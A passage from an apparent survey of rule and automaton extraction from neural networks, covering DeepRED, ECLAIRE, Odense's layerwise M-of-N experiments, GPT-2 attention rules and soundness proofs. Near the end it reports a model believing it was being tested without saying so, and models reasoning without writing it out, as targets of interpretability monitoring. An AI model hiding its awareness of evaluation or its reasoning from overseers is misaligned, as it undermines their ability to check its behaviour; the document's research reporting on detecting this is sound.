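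Other methods also avoid a fixed grid. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici divide the network's states according to what the network does in them. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) adapt a technique that starts with a separate state for each prefix of the sample strings and merges states that seem alike. They extracted faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages, as Weiss and colleagues had done earlier.

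### Automata from transformers

A transformer processes all the symbols of a string together, so it has no state that changes from one symbol to the next. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) construct substitute states for transformers that classify whole strings. Such a transformer adds a special token to the string and bases its answer on the final list of numbers for that token. Zhang and colleagues run the transformer separately on "0", "00", "001" and so on, treat the list from each run as a state, and then apply L-star as Weiss and colleagues do. They call the transitions a "simulation" because the transformer never moves from one of these states to the next. The resulting automaton can accurately summarize the transformer's answers, but it does not describe how the transformer computes them.

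Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, repeats Kolen's comparison with untrained networks, this time for transformers. The strings come from a process with four hidden states, which moves between them with fixed probabilities and emits one of six symbols at each step. X trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol, grouped their internal activity into four clusters, and estimated the probabilities of moving from one cluster to another. The table gives the distance between these estimates and the true probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

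| How well the symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Badly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy case, the trained transformers do well, but untrained ones do almost as well. Training clearly helps only in the middle case. In the hard case, the clusters are no better than shuffled ones.

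X also intervened on the trained transformers, replacing the activity at one position with the average activity of a chosen cluster. In the easy case, this reduced the distance between the output and what the corresponding hidden state should produce from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the average of a wrong cluster increased it to 0.938. So the output depends on the clusters, even though training did little to create them. This fits Kolen's suggestion that training mainly adjusts how the output depends on clusters that are already there. Interventions like this are better evidence about how a network works than clusters alone, but here they required knowing the true process, which is unknown for ordinary text.

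*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that any encoder-decoder transformer that uses floating-point numbers also has an exact automaton, of a special kind, that matches it bit for bit except in the final step, which turns scores into probabilities. The automaton makes one transition for each part of a layer, not one for each symbol. Each state is a string of bits containing all the numbers the transformer holds at a position. With 64 numbers of 16 bits each, that is 1,024 bits, or about 10³⁰⁸ possible states, so the automaton is no easier to understand than the transformer.

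Even a transformer that has learned a simple grammar may have no small equivalent automaton. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) considers languages in which phrases nest inside other phrases up to a fixed depth. A transformer can process such a string one level of nesting at a time, but the number of states in an equivalent finite automaton grows exponentially with the depth. For example, with one kind of bracket and at most eight levels, an automaton only has to count the open brackets, which takes ten states, including one for rejected strings. With two kinds, it has to track the kind of every open bracket in order, which takes 512 states.

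## Deep networks and language models

Decompositional methods describe each neuron in terms of the neurons that feed into it, so a deep network, which has many layers, needs a set of rules for each layer. One set derives the first hidden layer from the inputs, another derives the second hidden layer from the first, and so on up to the output. Following the rules from input to output requires applying every set in order, and the next set uses any wrong conclusions from the previous one as conditions.

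### How errors build up

If 100 rules are each right on 99% of inputs and their errors are independent, all of them are right together on only about 37%. That figure could be as high as 99% if the rules all fail on the same inputs, or as low as zero if each fails on a different 1%. Neurons in the same layer share their inputs, and an unusual input can bring many of them close to their thresholds at once. Real errors therefore probably overlap more than independent errors would, which would put the true figure above 37%. The only way to know is to run a sample of inputs through the whole set of rules and count how often all of them are right.

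An error in a hidden layer also does not always reach the output. Suppose the output rule is "Y if 2 of {H₁, H₂, H₃}" and the rule for each hidden neuron is wrong on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. When all three hidden neurons are on, Y is wrong only if at least two of their rules fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. When exactly two are on, one failure is usually enough, so Y is wrong about 2% of the time. By contrast, if Y depends on whether an odd number of 20 hidden neurons are on, each failure reverses the answer, and Y is wrong on about 17% of inputs.

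The output's error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of all the rules it relies on, even if their errors are not independent. For ten rules that are each wrong on 0.1% of inputs, this limit is a useful 1%. For 100 rules that are each wrong on 1% of inputs, it is 100% and therefore uninformative.

### DeepRED and ECLAIRE

Until 2016, most decompositional methods could handle only one hidden layer. One of them was CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001. It first trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from the values of the hidden neurons. A path in that tree might give the rule

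*Class 1 if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6.*

CRED then trains another tree for each condition, such as h₂ > 0.5, to predict from the inputs whether the condition holds. It replaces the condition with the resulting rules.

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended this to any number of layers by working backwards from the output and training new trees for every condition at every layer. The number of rules can grow very quickly when DeepRED merges the layers. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each condition is replaced by four alternative rules with three conditions of their own. Any alternative for one condition can be combined with any alternative for the others, so the original rule becomes 4³ = 64 rules with nine conditions each. One more layer turns each of those into 4⁹ rules, or about 16.8 million in total. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions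 as it merges, but often not enough of them to keep the rule set manageable.

Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five networks with a range of settings, allowing each run 24 hours and 10,000 megabytes of memory:

| Task | Neurons per layer | Runs | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 1 against other digits | 784, 10, 5, 2 | 21 | 4 |
| Recognizing a letter | 16, 40, 30, 26 | 36 | 26 |
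| Artificial, hard for decision trees | 5, 10, 5, 2 | 36 | 11 |
| Artificial, easier for decision trees | 5, 10, 5, 2 | 36 | 23 |
| Odd number of eight inputs | 8, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 12 |

About 46% of the runs failed, mostly because they ran out of memory during merging. For the digit network, runs finished only if a pruning step had first removed unimportant inputs.

DeepRED did best on the odd-number network. From 150 of the 256 input patterns, it extracted rules with perfect fidelity, whereas a decision tree trained directly on the network's outputs never did better than guessing. The network combines its inputs in pairs, so DeepRED needs examples of the four combinations of each pair but not of every combination of all eight inputs. But Zilke and colleagues built this network by hand, and a trained network may not divide a problem so neatly. On the easier artificial task, the directly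 trained tree was more compact than DeepRED's rules and had higher fidelity. DeepRED's rules for the odd-number network are also hard to read, because merging the layers produces 128 rules with 1,024 conditions in total, even though the network is small.

The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) describes a later version, REM-D, which uses a better tree-learning program and merges rules as soon as it finds them. REM-D's running time still grows exponentially with the depth of the network. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which avoids this growth and substitutes whole rules instead of single conditions.

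ECLAIRE runs the training inputs through the network and records the values in every hidden layer. For each layer separately, it trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from those values, and each path through the tree is a rule. For each rule, it then trains another tree to predict from the inputs whether all the rule's conditions hold. Each path that ends in "yes" becomes a new rule with the original rule's conclusion. The new rules from all the layers go into one pool and vote on each new input. If two rules turn into N₁ and N₂ new ones, the total is N₁ + N₂, because the new rules don't have to be combined with each other. The running time grows in proportion to the number of layers and at most with the cube of the number of training examples.

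ECLAIRE relates each hidden layer directly to the inputs, so errors do not pass from layer to layer. However, its rules do not describe how one layer leads to the next.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a pedagogical method, a decision tree trained on the network's answers. Each cell gives the fidelity, the number of rules and the running time in seconds, averaged over five runs:

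| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Tree trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two inputs, among ten | 88.1%; 9,150; 391 | 91.4%; 87; 4 | 53.0%; 1; 0.2 |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical type | 92.3%; 4,141; 329 | 94.7%; 48; 61 | 93.0%; 22; 21 |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%; 599; 523 | 89.4%; 30; 54 | 89.3%; 13; 17 |
| Particle detection, MAGIC | 81.0%; 5,143; 708 | 87.4%; 396; 58 | 85.4%; 58; 3 |
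| Particle detection, MiniBooNE | 86.4%; 263; 3,983 | 94.6%; 1,485; 2,931 | 94.1%; 151; 87 |
| 26 letters | 4.1%; 16,203; 2,849 | 55.7%; 1,219; 473 | 60.3%; 468; 5 |

ECLAIRE beats DeepRED on every task, though only just on tissue type. Its advantage over the plain tree is less impressive. On the first task, no single condition helps to predict the answer, so a tree built without the hidden layers has no basis for choosing its first split. On the next four tasks, ECLAIRE gains between 0.1 and 2 percentage points of fidelity over the tree but needs two to ten times as many rules. The comparison for tissue type means little because 91.3% of the cases belong to one class, and always predicting that class would be more accurate than any of the extracted rule sets.

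When the task was to distinguish 26 letters, the plain tree did better than ECLAIRE. The rules from a variant of ECLAIRE that also treats the inputs as a layer agreed with the network on only 64.7% of the letters. All of these networks were small even by 2021 standards, with at most five hidden layers and at most 128 neurons in each.

### Odense's layer-by-layer experiments

When a method like DeepRED produces poor rules, it is hard to tell whether single neurons lack good short rules or whether good rules combine badly. Odense separated the two problems in his 2019 thesis by giving each rule the network's actual values for the layer below, so that mistakes in other rules could not affect it. Each rule's error therefore measures how well one M-of-N rule can describe one neuron. Most of these experiments also appear in Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from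 Deep Convolutional Networks*.

The search for a neuron's rule has five steps:

1. Choose a cut point for the neuron, so that "above the cut" counts as on. The best cut is the one that removes the most uncertainty about the network's final answer.
2. Choose a cut point for each of the neuron's inputs in the same way, this time to remove uncertainty about whether the neuron is on. If the connecting weight is negative, use the negated condition.
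3. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights, largest first.
4. Score the rule "M of the first N conditions" for every possible M and N.
5. Keep the rule with the lowest value of L = error + β × complexity.

The error is 1 minus the rule's fidelity, and the complexity is Odense's count of literals, M × C(N, M), on a logarithmic scale:

complexity = log(M × C(N, M)) / log(largest possible value of M × C(N, M))

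A rule with one condition scores 0, and the most complex rule possible for the neuron scores 1. The number β sets the penalty for complexity, so if β is 0, only errors count.

Sorting the conditions makes the search fast. For a neuron with 25 inputs, it leaves 327 M-of-N rules to score out of about 14 trillion. Odense proves that the search still finds the best rule if the inputs are on or off and all combinations are equally common, because the N largest weights then always give the best N conditions. Real inputs don't usually meet these assumptions. If two neighbouring pixels nearly always have the same brightness, for example, the second adds almost nothing to a rule that already contains the first, however large its weight.

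Odense demonstrates the search on a network that classifies small pictures of clothing from a dataset called Fashion-MNIST. The network is convolutional, which means that its early layers apply the same small set of weights, a filter, to every patch of the image. The neuron in the example has a patch of 5 by 5 pixels as its input, and the search found four rules for it as the penalty increased:

| Rule | Error | Complexity |
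|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 6.1% | 0.227 |
| 2-of-4 | 7.7% | 0.138 |
| 2-of-3 | 10.0% | 0.099 |
| 1-of-1 | 33.0% | 0 |

The 3-of-6 rule has the lowest L when β is below about 0.18, the 2-of-4 rule when β is between about 0.18 and 0.59, and the 2-of-3 rule when β is between about 0.59 and 2.3. Even the most complex of the four rules uses only 6 of the 25 pixels.

To see how much worse the shortcuts made his rules, Odense compared them with those of CORELS, a slower program that finds provably optimal lists of rules. On the first layer of a small network that rates used cars, CORELS reached an accuracy of 93.4% at a complexity of 0.124, and his search reached 90.3% at 0.131. On the second layer, CORELS reached 99.05% and his search 98.4%, at nearly equal complexity. His rules for the first layer make almost 50% more errors than the optimal ones, though Odense calls such differences marginal. CORELS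 ran out of memory on a network for the promoter problem, so nobody knows how far from optimal the rules for larger networks are.

The main experiment used three networks that recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each has two convolutional layers with 16 and 8 filters, then a layer of 128 neurons and a softmax layer, which turns ten scores into a probability for each digit. One network uses ReLU in its convolutional layers and another uses tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. Odense trained both end to end. He trained the first three layers of the third network as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input, and added the softmax layer afterwards. For each filter, he tested only the neuron that was most informative about the network's answer, using 5,000 test images.

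In the two convolutional layers, rules for the ReLU and tanh networks had about the same lowest error, but much simpler rules came close to it for the tanh network. Odense's explanation is that tanh neurons level off, so fewer of their inputs have a small effect. In the second layer, rules for the tanh network had an error of 6.6% at a complexity of 0.18 and 8.4% at 0.048, while rules for the autoencoder had 6.1% at 0.144 and 9.6% at 0.053. If the rules for the eight tested neurons each had an error of about 6% and their errors were independent, all eight would be right together on only about 61% of images.

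In both networks trained end to end, the layer of 128 neurons was the hardest to describe with rules. Many of its inputs seem to have too little effect individually to be included in a rule, but a large effect together. Errors stayed high even for the most complex rules, so no choice of β helped. The autoencoder's third layer was easier to describe, and its errors rose sharply only when the complexity fell below 0.08.

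The final layer was different. For the networks trained from end to end, rules with an average complexity of 0.087 had an error that Odense prints as 0.013%. The figure is probably a fraction, 0.013, since his own table gives an accuracy of 98.7% for the final layer of a digit network. He repeated the test on the final layers of other networks:

| Task | Accuracy, no penalty | Complexity | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity |
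|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 40 people | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothing | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |
| Used cars | 99.9% | 0.18 | 99.7% | 0 |
| Promoters | 99.1% | 0.9 | 96.4% | 0.06 |
| Proteins in E. coli | 96.8% | 0.145 | 96.5% | 0.06 |

"Accuracy" here means fidelity, the rules' agreement with the network. For digits, a small penalty made the rules much simpler and lowered fidelity by 0.9 percentage points. With 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.7 is about that of a 30-of-100 rule, and 0.06 about that of a 3-of-9 rule. Each output unit is off most of the time, which only partly explains the high scores. If a unit is on for one digit in ten, always answering "off" would score 90%, but a fidelity of 98.7% still corresponds to a κ of about 0.93. Ten such rules with independent errors would all match the network on about 88%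 of images.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that the results "at least tentatively" support the view that rule extraction from hidden layers is impractical. The caution is appropriate because the networks were few and small, and each neuron got only one M-of-N rule and one cut point. More cut points or a wider choice of rules might do better but would add complexity. Extracting rules from the final layer is not always easy either, since the final layer on top of the autoencoder had no accurate rules at any complexity.

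Odense also argues that there is no point in combining the rules of all layers into one hierarchy, because the hierarchy could be no better than its worst layer. That does not quite follow, since a final-layer rule may use only nine of the 128 hidden neurons, and errors in the other 119 would not affect it. The hierarchy would depend on how well rules can describe those nine, which his averages do not show.

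Even a short and accurate rule for the final layer is hard to interpret on its own, because its conditions refer to unnamed hidden neurons. Odense tried to explain these neurons with pictures highlighting the parts of an image that affect them most. He sees the rules for the final layer and the pictures for earlier layers as parts of a single explanation.

The high fidelity of the final-layer rules depends heavily on which images one tests. Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 adversarial examples, images with small changes chosen to fool the digit network. The network misclassified all of them, but after they replaced its final layer with extracted rules, it classified 376 correctly. The rules therefore disagreed with the original network on at least 37.6% of these images, compared with about 1% of ordinary ones. They suggest that rules may be more robust against such attacks, but the experiment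 is weak evidence of this because the attack targeted the original network and not the rules.

### Rules for attention in GPT-2

The logic that expresses transformers describes what they can compute, and automata summarize how a particular transformer classifies whole strings, but neither provides rules for the internal parts of a trained language model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted such rules from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

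Friedman and colleagues extract rules that describe attention heads. Every attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes its own weighted average of information from the current and earlier tokens. The individual numbers in a head's inputs and outputs rarely have a clear meaning, so the rules use features instead. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite a list of activation values as a sum of a few features, which are patterns from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has a recognizable meaning, such as "this token is a word for a vehicle".

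The extraction then goes as follows:

1. Describe the head's input with a ready-made dictionary of 24,576 features, and train a dictionary of 2,048 features for its output.
2. Pick an output feature. For each input feature k, calculate a value score, which measures how much k promotes the output feature when the head attends to a token that has k.
3. For each pair of input features q and k, calculate an attention score, which measures how strongly a token with q attends to a token with k.
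4. Keep the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. This reduces about 604 million pairs to 10,000.
5. Rank these pairs by the product of their two scores, or by how strongly the output feature responds on sample text when a pair's attention score changes.
6. Turn each of the best pairs into a rule, and join the rules with "or".

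Both scores come directly from the weights:

value score(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ

Here d_q and dₖ are the patterns for the input features, u is the pattern used to detect the output feature, and the three matrices W are the head's weights. If both scores are positive, the result is a skip-gram rule, "k, then later q, activates the output feature". For one feature in the first layer, a single rule with "If" as k and "then" as q accounts for most of the feature's behaviour. Another feature, which responds to text about cars, needs a longer list of rules that includes "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat".

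To test the rules, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features from each head and used the rules to predict whether each feature was active. About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most features well, but the resulting 200 conditions are a lot for a person to read for just one of the 2,048 features in one head. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules still described them less well, possibly because the dictionaries are poorly suited to those layers.

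Many of the failures occur because the weights in an attention head always add up to 1, so a token that attracts attention takes it away from the others. One feature responds to "com" at the end of a web address because the head attends to the earlier "://". If "twitter" also occurs in the text, it attracts more attention than "://" and suppresses the feature. Suppose "://" has an unnormalized weight of e² and "twitter" one of e³, and no other token matters. A single "twitter" then reduces the share of attention on "://" from 1 to about 0.27, and four copies reduce it to about 0.08. When Friedman and colleagues put a distracting word in front of a text up to four times in GPT-2, the feature's activation fell further with each copy.

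A correct rule, called an absence rule, would need the condition "unless a distractor is present". Distractors were found for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer and for a majority of features overall. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contain a skip-gram also contain its distractor, so a skip-gram rule can hold in most texts and still fail when someone adds a distractor. Averages in graph networks cause the same difficulty, because enough additional neighbours can reverse an answer.

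Other exceptions arise when a feature depends on how many times a word appears. One first-layer feature becomes more active when "games" appears several times, and a rule that only checks whether the word is present doesn't capture this. Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few such cases and did not extract counting rules automatically.

The test was also fairly easy. Its positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most, and its negative examples were random texts that did not activate it at all. A random sample rarely includes near misses, such as a text that contains the skip-gram but not quite the right context. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it easier to achieve high precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. They also count precision as 1 when the rules never predict that a feature is active.

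Nobody has yet combined these rules into a description of all of GPT-2. In the first layer, the input features correspond to particular tokens, so people can read the rules directly. In later layers, the conditions are features that need rules of their own, and the method does not cover the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. A complete set of rules would therefore accumulate errors as DeepRED does, even though GPT-2 is tiny compared with the language models of 2026.

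### Descriptions that are not rules

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to describe single neurons in language models. The usual view is that networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron, so researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate them. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay he presents as a working hypothesis, that this view rests on a misreading of early evidence. His main example is InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. This fits Odense's finding that the choice between tanh and ReLU affects how simple the rules can be.

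*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". According to a summary by the forum user testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the prediction error by only 2.9%. If so, the many slightly relevant inputs that made Odense's rules fail may matter less in these networks. The same user cautions that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the result applies to those companies' unpublished architectures. The neuron descriptions are written in ordinary language. A person can judge whether a description fits, but it has no exact logical models, and no program can derive what the network will do from 1,000 such descriptions.

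A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, one trained to turn a list of activation values into text and the other to turn the text back into activation values (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The closer the reconstructed values are to the originals, the more information the text has preserved. This closeness resembles a fidelity score, but it measures the two models together. The second model might recover the values from details of wording that mean something else to a human reader, and the training does not directly reward faithful explanations. Even so, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped uncover cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

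Some of the largest groups in the field no longer treat a complete description as their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a language model does not put into words and finding its cause.

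Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs now. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may catch less unwanted behaviour by reading what a model writes. People investigating such behaviour, including attacks on real computer systems, also need to know what happened inside the model when it acted. The change is therefore only weak evidence about exact description. It suggests that a team with full access to the weights does not expect a complete account soon enough to meet these needs, but not that such an account is impossible. The team was not extracting logical rules, so its decision does not show that approximate rules for a particular layer or feature would fail.

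## Proving that an extracted rule holds

A fidelity score covers only the tested inputs. A rule is sound if it holds for the network on every input in a stated domain, such as all patterns of three on/off inputs. One counterexample shows that a rule is unsound, but successful tests prove it sound only if they cover the whole domain.

The earlier neuron Y turns on when X₁ is on or when X₂ and X₃ are both on. The rule "Y if X₂" fails only at (0, 1, 0), so it makes no errors on any sample that lacks this pattern. The rule "Y if X₁" is sound because Y is on for all four patterns in which X₁ is on.

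The term comes from logic, where, as Odense explains, a system of deduction is sound if it derives only what a knowledge base entails and complete if it derives everything the knowledge base entails. By analogy, a set of extracted rules is sound if every rule in it is sound, and complete if it has full coverage, leaving no input in the domain without an answer. "Y if X₁" covers only half of the patterns. Three more rules complete the set:

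*Y if X₂ and X₃.*

*Not Y if not X₁ and not X₂.*

*Not Y if not X₁ and not X₃.*

Researchers also use "complete" in looser ways. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* uses it to mean coverage, whether full or partial. In *Fewer Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, d'Avila Garcez (2005) calls an extraction method complete if its rules come ever closer to the network's exact behaviour.

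If every rule in a set is sound, the set can disagree with the network only on inputs that no rule covers, so any loss of fidelity comes from gaps in the rules.

### Testing every pattern, or fewer

A lookup table is a sound and complete set of rules for a network with a few on/off inputs. However, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler point out in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* that such a table is usually highly redundant and as hard to understand as the network.

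Lehmann and colleagues show how to avoid the redundancy when rules without negations can describe the network. Like the subset method, their program starts with the fewest active inputs and adds no rule where an earlier one already applies, but it runs the whole network instead of adding up one neuron's weights. For Y, it returns "Y if X₁" and "Y if X₂ and X₃". They prove that the resulting set is the shortest possible and the only one with no redundant rules or conditions.

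When rules contain negations, there may be several such sets. "Y if A" and "Y if not A" are together equivalent to the fact Y, but neither rule makes the other redundant, so a program that only deletes redundant rules will keep both.

The program still needs 2ⁿ runs for n inputs. In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) reduce this number by partially ordering the input patterns, so that the result for one pattern can determine the results for others. Turning on an input of Y never turns Y off, so if Y is on for (1, 0, 0), it must also be on for the three other patterns with X₁ on. If Y is off for (0, 1, 0), it must also be off for (0, 0, 0). Testing (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) is therefore enough to determine Y for all eight patterns.

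Garcez and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete for what they call regular networks, whose weights have a structure that suits such an ordering. Other networks always contain regular subnetworks, so the method extracts rules from each subnetwork and combines the rules. The combined rules are still sound, but "we have to drop completeness", as D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay acknowledge in an earlier technical report on the method, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (1998).

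Combining separate pieces can lose rules. Suppose two hidden neurons have values from 0 to 1 and count as on from 0.5 upwards, and an output turns on when their values add up to at least 1.2. When both hidden neurons are on, their sum is only guaranteed to be at least 1, so a cautious method cannot conclude that the output is on. But if every input that turns both neurons on gives each a value of at least 0.9, the output is always on in these cases. The method misses this rule because it analyses the output without considering which hidden values can occur.

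In tests on standard examples and real applications, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues found that the rules can reach "very high fidelity". Since the rules are sound, any remaining disagreement with the network should come from inputs they do not cover. D'Avila Garcez considers soundness a requirement. He mentions networks that diagnose faults in power plants. The network triggers safety procedures at once, and the extracted rules explain the fault afterwards. An unsound rule could give engineers an explanation that does not fit the network.

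### Validity intervals

With continuous inputs, nobody can test every case. In 1994, Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, described a method called validity interval analysis, which can prove a rule for infinitely many inputs at once. It is a proof by contradiction. The method assumes that some input satisfies the rule's conditions but not its conclusion, and then tries to show that no such input exists:

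1. Give each input the interval that the rule allows, and give the output the interval that would violate the rule. Every other neuron starts with the widest interval possible.
2. Work forwards. For each neuron, find the smallest and largest values that the intervals in the layer below allow, and narrow its interval accordingly.
3. Work backwards. For each neuron, remove the values that are incompatible with the intervals in the layer above.
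4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a contradiction appears or the intervals stop shrinking.

A contradiction proves the rule. If the intervals settle without one, the rule may be true or false.

Each neuron in Thrun's networks applies a smooth, increasing function to its weighted sum, so an interval for the neuron's value can be converted into an interval for that sum. The constraints within one layer are then all linear, so the intervals can be narrowed by linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints.

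A small network is enough to show how the method works and how it can fail. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden ReLU neurons:

h₁ = x₁

h₂ = x₂

h₃ = (x₁ + x₂)/2

The output turns on when h₁ + h₂ − 1.5h₃ is at least 0.2. Substituting the inputs shows that this sum is always (x₁ + x₂)/4. The output is therefore on whenever both inputs are at least 0.6, and so also whenever both are at least 0.8. The method, which does not make this substitution, proves only the second of these rules:

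| Step | Both inputs at least 0.8 | Both inputs at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards: range of each hidden neuron | 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Forwards: lowest possible sum | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Backwards: if the output is off, h₁ and h₂ are at most | 0.9 | 1 |
| Backwards: if the output is off, h₃ is at least | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Highest h₃ that the inputs then allow | 0.9 | 1 |
| Result | contradiction, so the rule is proved | no contradiction |

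In the first case, the forward step alone is not enough, because a sum of 0.1 would leave the output off. The backward step then shows that h₃ would have to be at least 0.93, which is impossible because h₃ is the average of two inputs that are each at most 0.9.

In the second case, further rounds change nothing. When examining the output, the method allows combinations such as h₁ = h₂ = 0.6 and h₃ = 1, which no input can produce. Thrun acknowledges that linear programming analyses the layers independently, which makes the method too conservative and can prevent it from detecting correct rules. A non-linear technique that considers several layers at once could prove more rules, but Thrun warns that efficient techniques of this kind might accept rules that do not describe the network accurately.

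Another remedy is to split the rule. If we divide the range from 0.6 to 1 into four equal parts for each input, we get 16 smaller rules. The method can prove all of them, which proves the original rule. But with ten inputs, the same division would give more than a million smaller rules.

### Finding rules to prove

Thrun suggests several ways to get the candidate rules that the method needs. One is to start with a single example, which is a rule that covers one point, and gradually widen its intervals while the method can still prove the rule. Another is to start with a very general rule, such as "every input belongs to this class", and split it whenever the proof fails. A third is to train a decision tree on the network's training data and check the tree's rules against the network. Because finding rules is separate from proving them, a procedure with no guarantees can supply the candidates.

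Thrun used the first approach on a robot arm with five joints. A network with five hidden neurons predicts the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. An arrangement of the joints is safe if the tip is not below the surface of the table the arm stands on. The network learned from 8,192 examples. To extract rules, Thrun picked random arrangements and started a new rule from each one that no earlier rule covered.

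One arrangement, with joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, led to this rule:

*If the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, then safe.*

The rule could have had ten conditions, an upper and a lower limit for each angle, but the method removed eight of them. The remaining two cover 17.1% of all possible arrangements. Few rules were as general as this:

| Rules extracted | Average share covered by each rule | Share covered by all of them together |
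|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough to cover more than half of the space, which does not fit these figures. The rules overlap heavily, since the first ten would cover about 98% of the space if they did not.

After 10,000 rules, 15.6% of the space was still uncovered. The gaps are mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe arrangements, where only very specific rules can be proved. As with the diagonal line across the square, no finite number of boxes can fill the space right up to a curved boundary. An operator could be cautious and treat every uncovered arrangement as unsafe, but this would rule out many harmless movements.

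The proofs also apply to the network, not the arm. If the network predicts that the tip is just above the table when it is just below, a sound rule can still classify the arrangement as safe. Thrun describes the network as considerably accurate, but anyone relying on the rules would also need a limit on the network's errors.

Thrun expected the approach to suit deep networks, because it relates inputs directly to outputs and the errors of approximate rules do not build up from layer to layer. The rules stay sound however many layers there are. But because the method treats layers separately, each additional layer can make the intervals too wide, so it may prove fewer rules. Thrun also wrote that neural networks are "their own best description", and doubted that techniques for turning arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules would ever exist.

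### How hard it is to check a rule

Wurm examined how the difficulty of checking a rule depends on its form. He considers four forms:

- Propositional rules combine interval conditions, such as "x₁ is between 1 and 2", with "and", "or" and "not".
- Oblique rules also allow conditions on weighted sums, such as "x₁ + 2x₂ is at most 3".
- M-of-N rules require at least, at most or exactly a given number of conditions to hold.
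- Monotonicity rules compare two inputs, for example "if x₁ increases and x₂ decreases, the output does not fall".

Wurm reduces checking a monotonicity rule to checking an oblique rule. He places two copies of the network side by side, gives each copy one of the two inputs being compared, and treats the two copies as a single network.

For ReLU networks, checking rules of any of these forms is co-NP-complete. A question is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A counterexample is the obvious proof here, but its coordinates could have too many digits for the proof to be short. Wurm instead records which ReLU neurons are active and which of the rule's conditions hold. With these fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether a matching input exists.

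"Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. Wurm proves this by turning a logical formula into a network for which a very simple rule holds exactly when no assignment of truth values makes the formula true. Take this formula with two clauses (Wurm's have three literals each):

*(A or B) and (not A or not B)*

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each atom. If cut(z) limits a value to the range from 0 to 1, which a few ReLU neurons can do, the construction has three steps:

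1. For an atom with input a, compute cut(2a − 1) for the atom and cut(1 − 2a) for its negation. At least one of the two is always 0.
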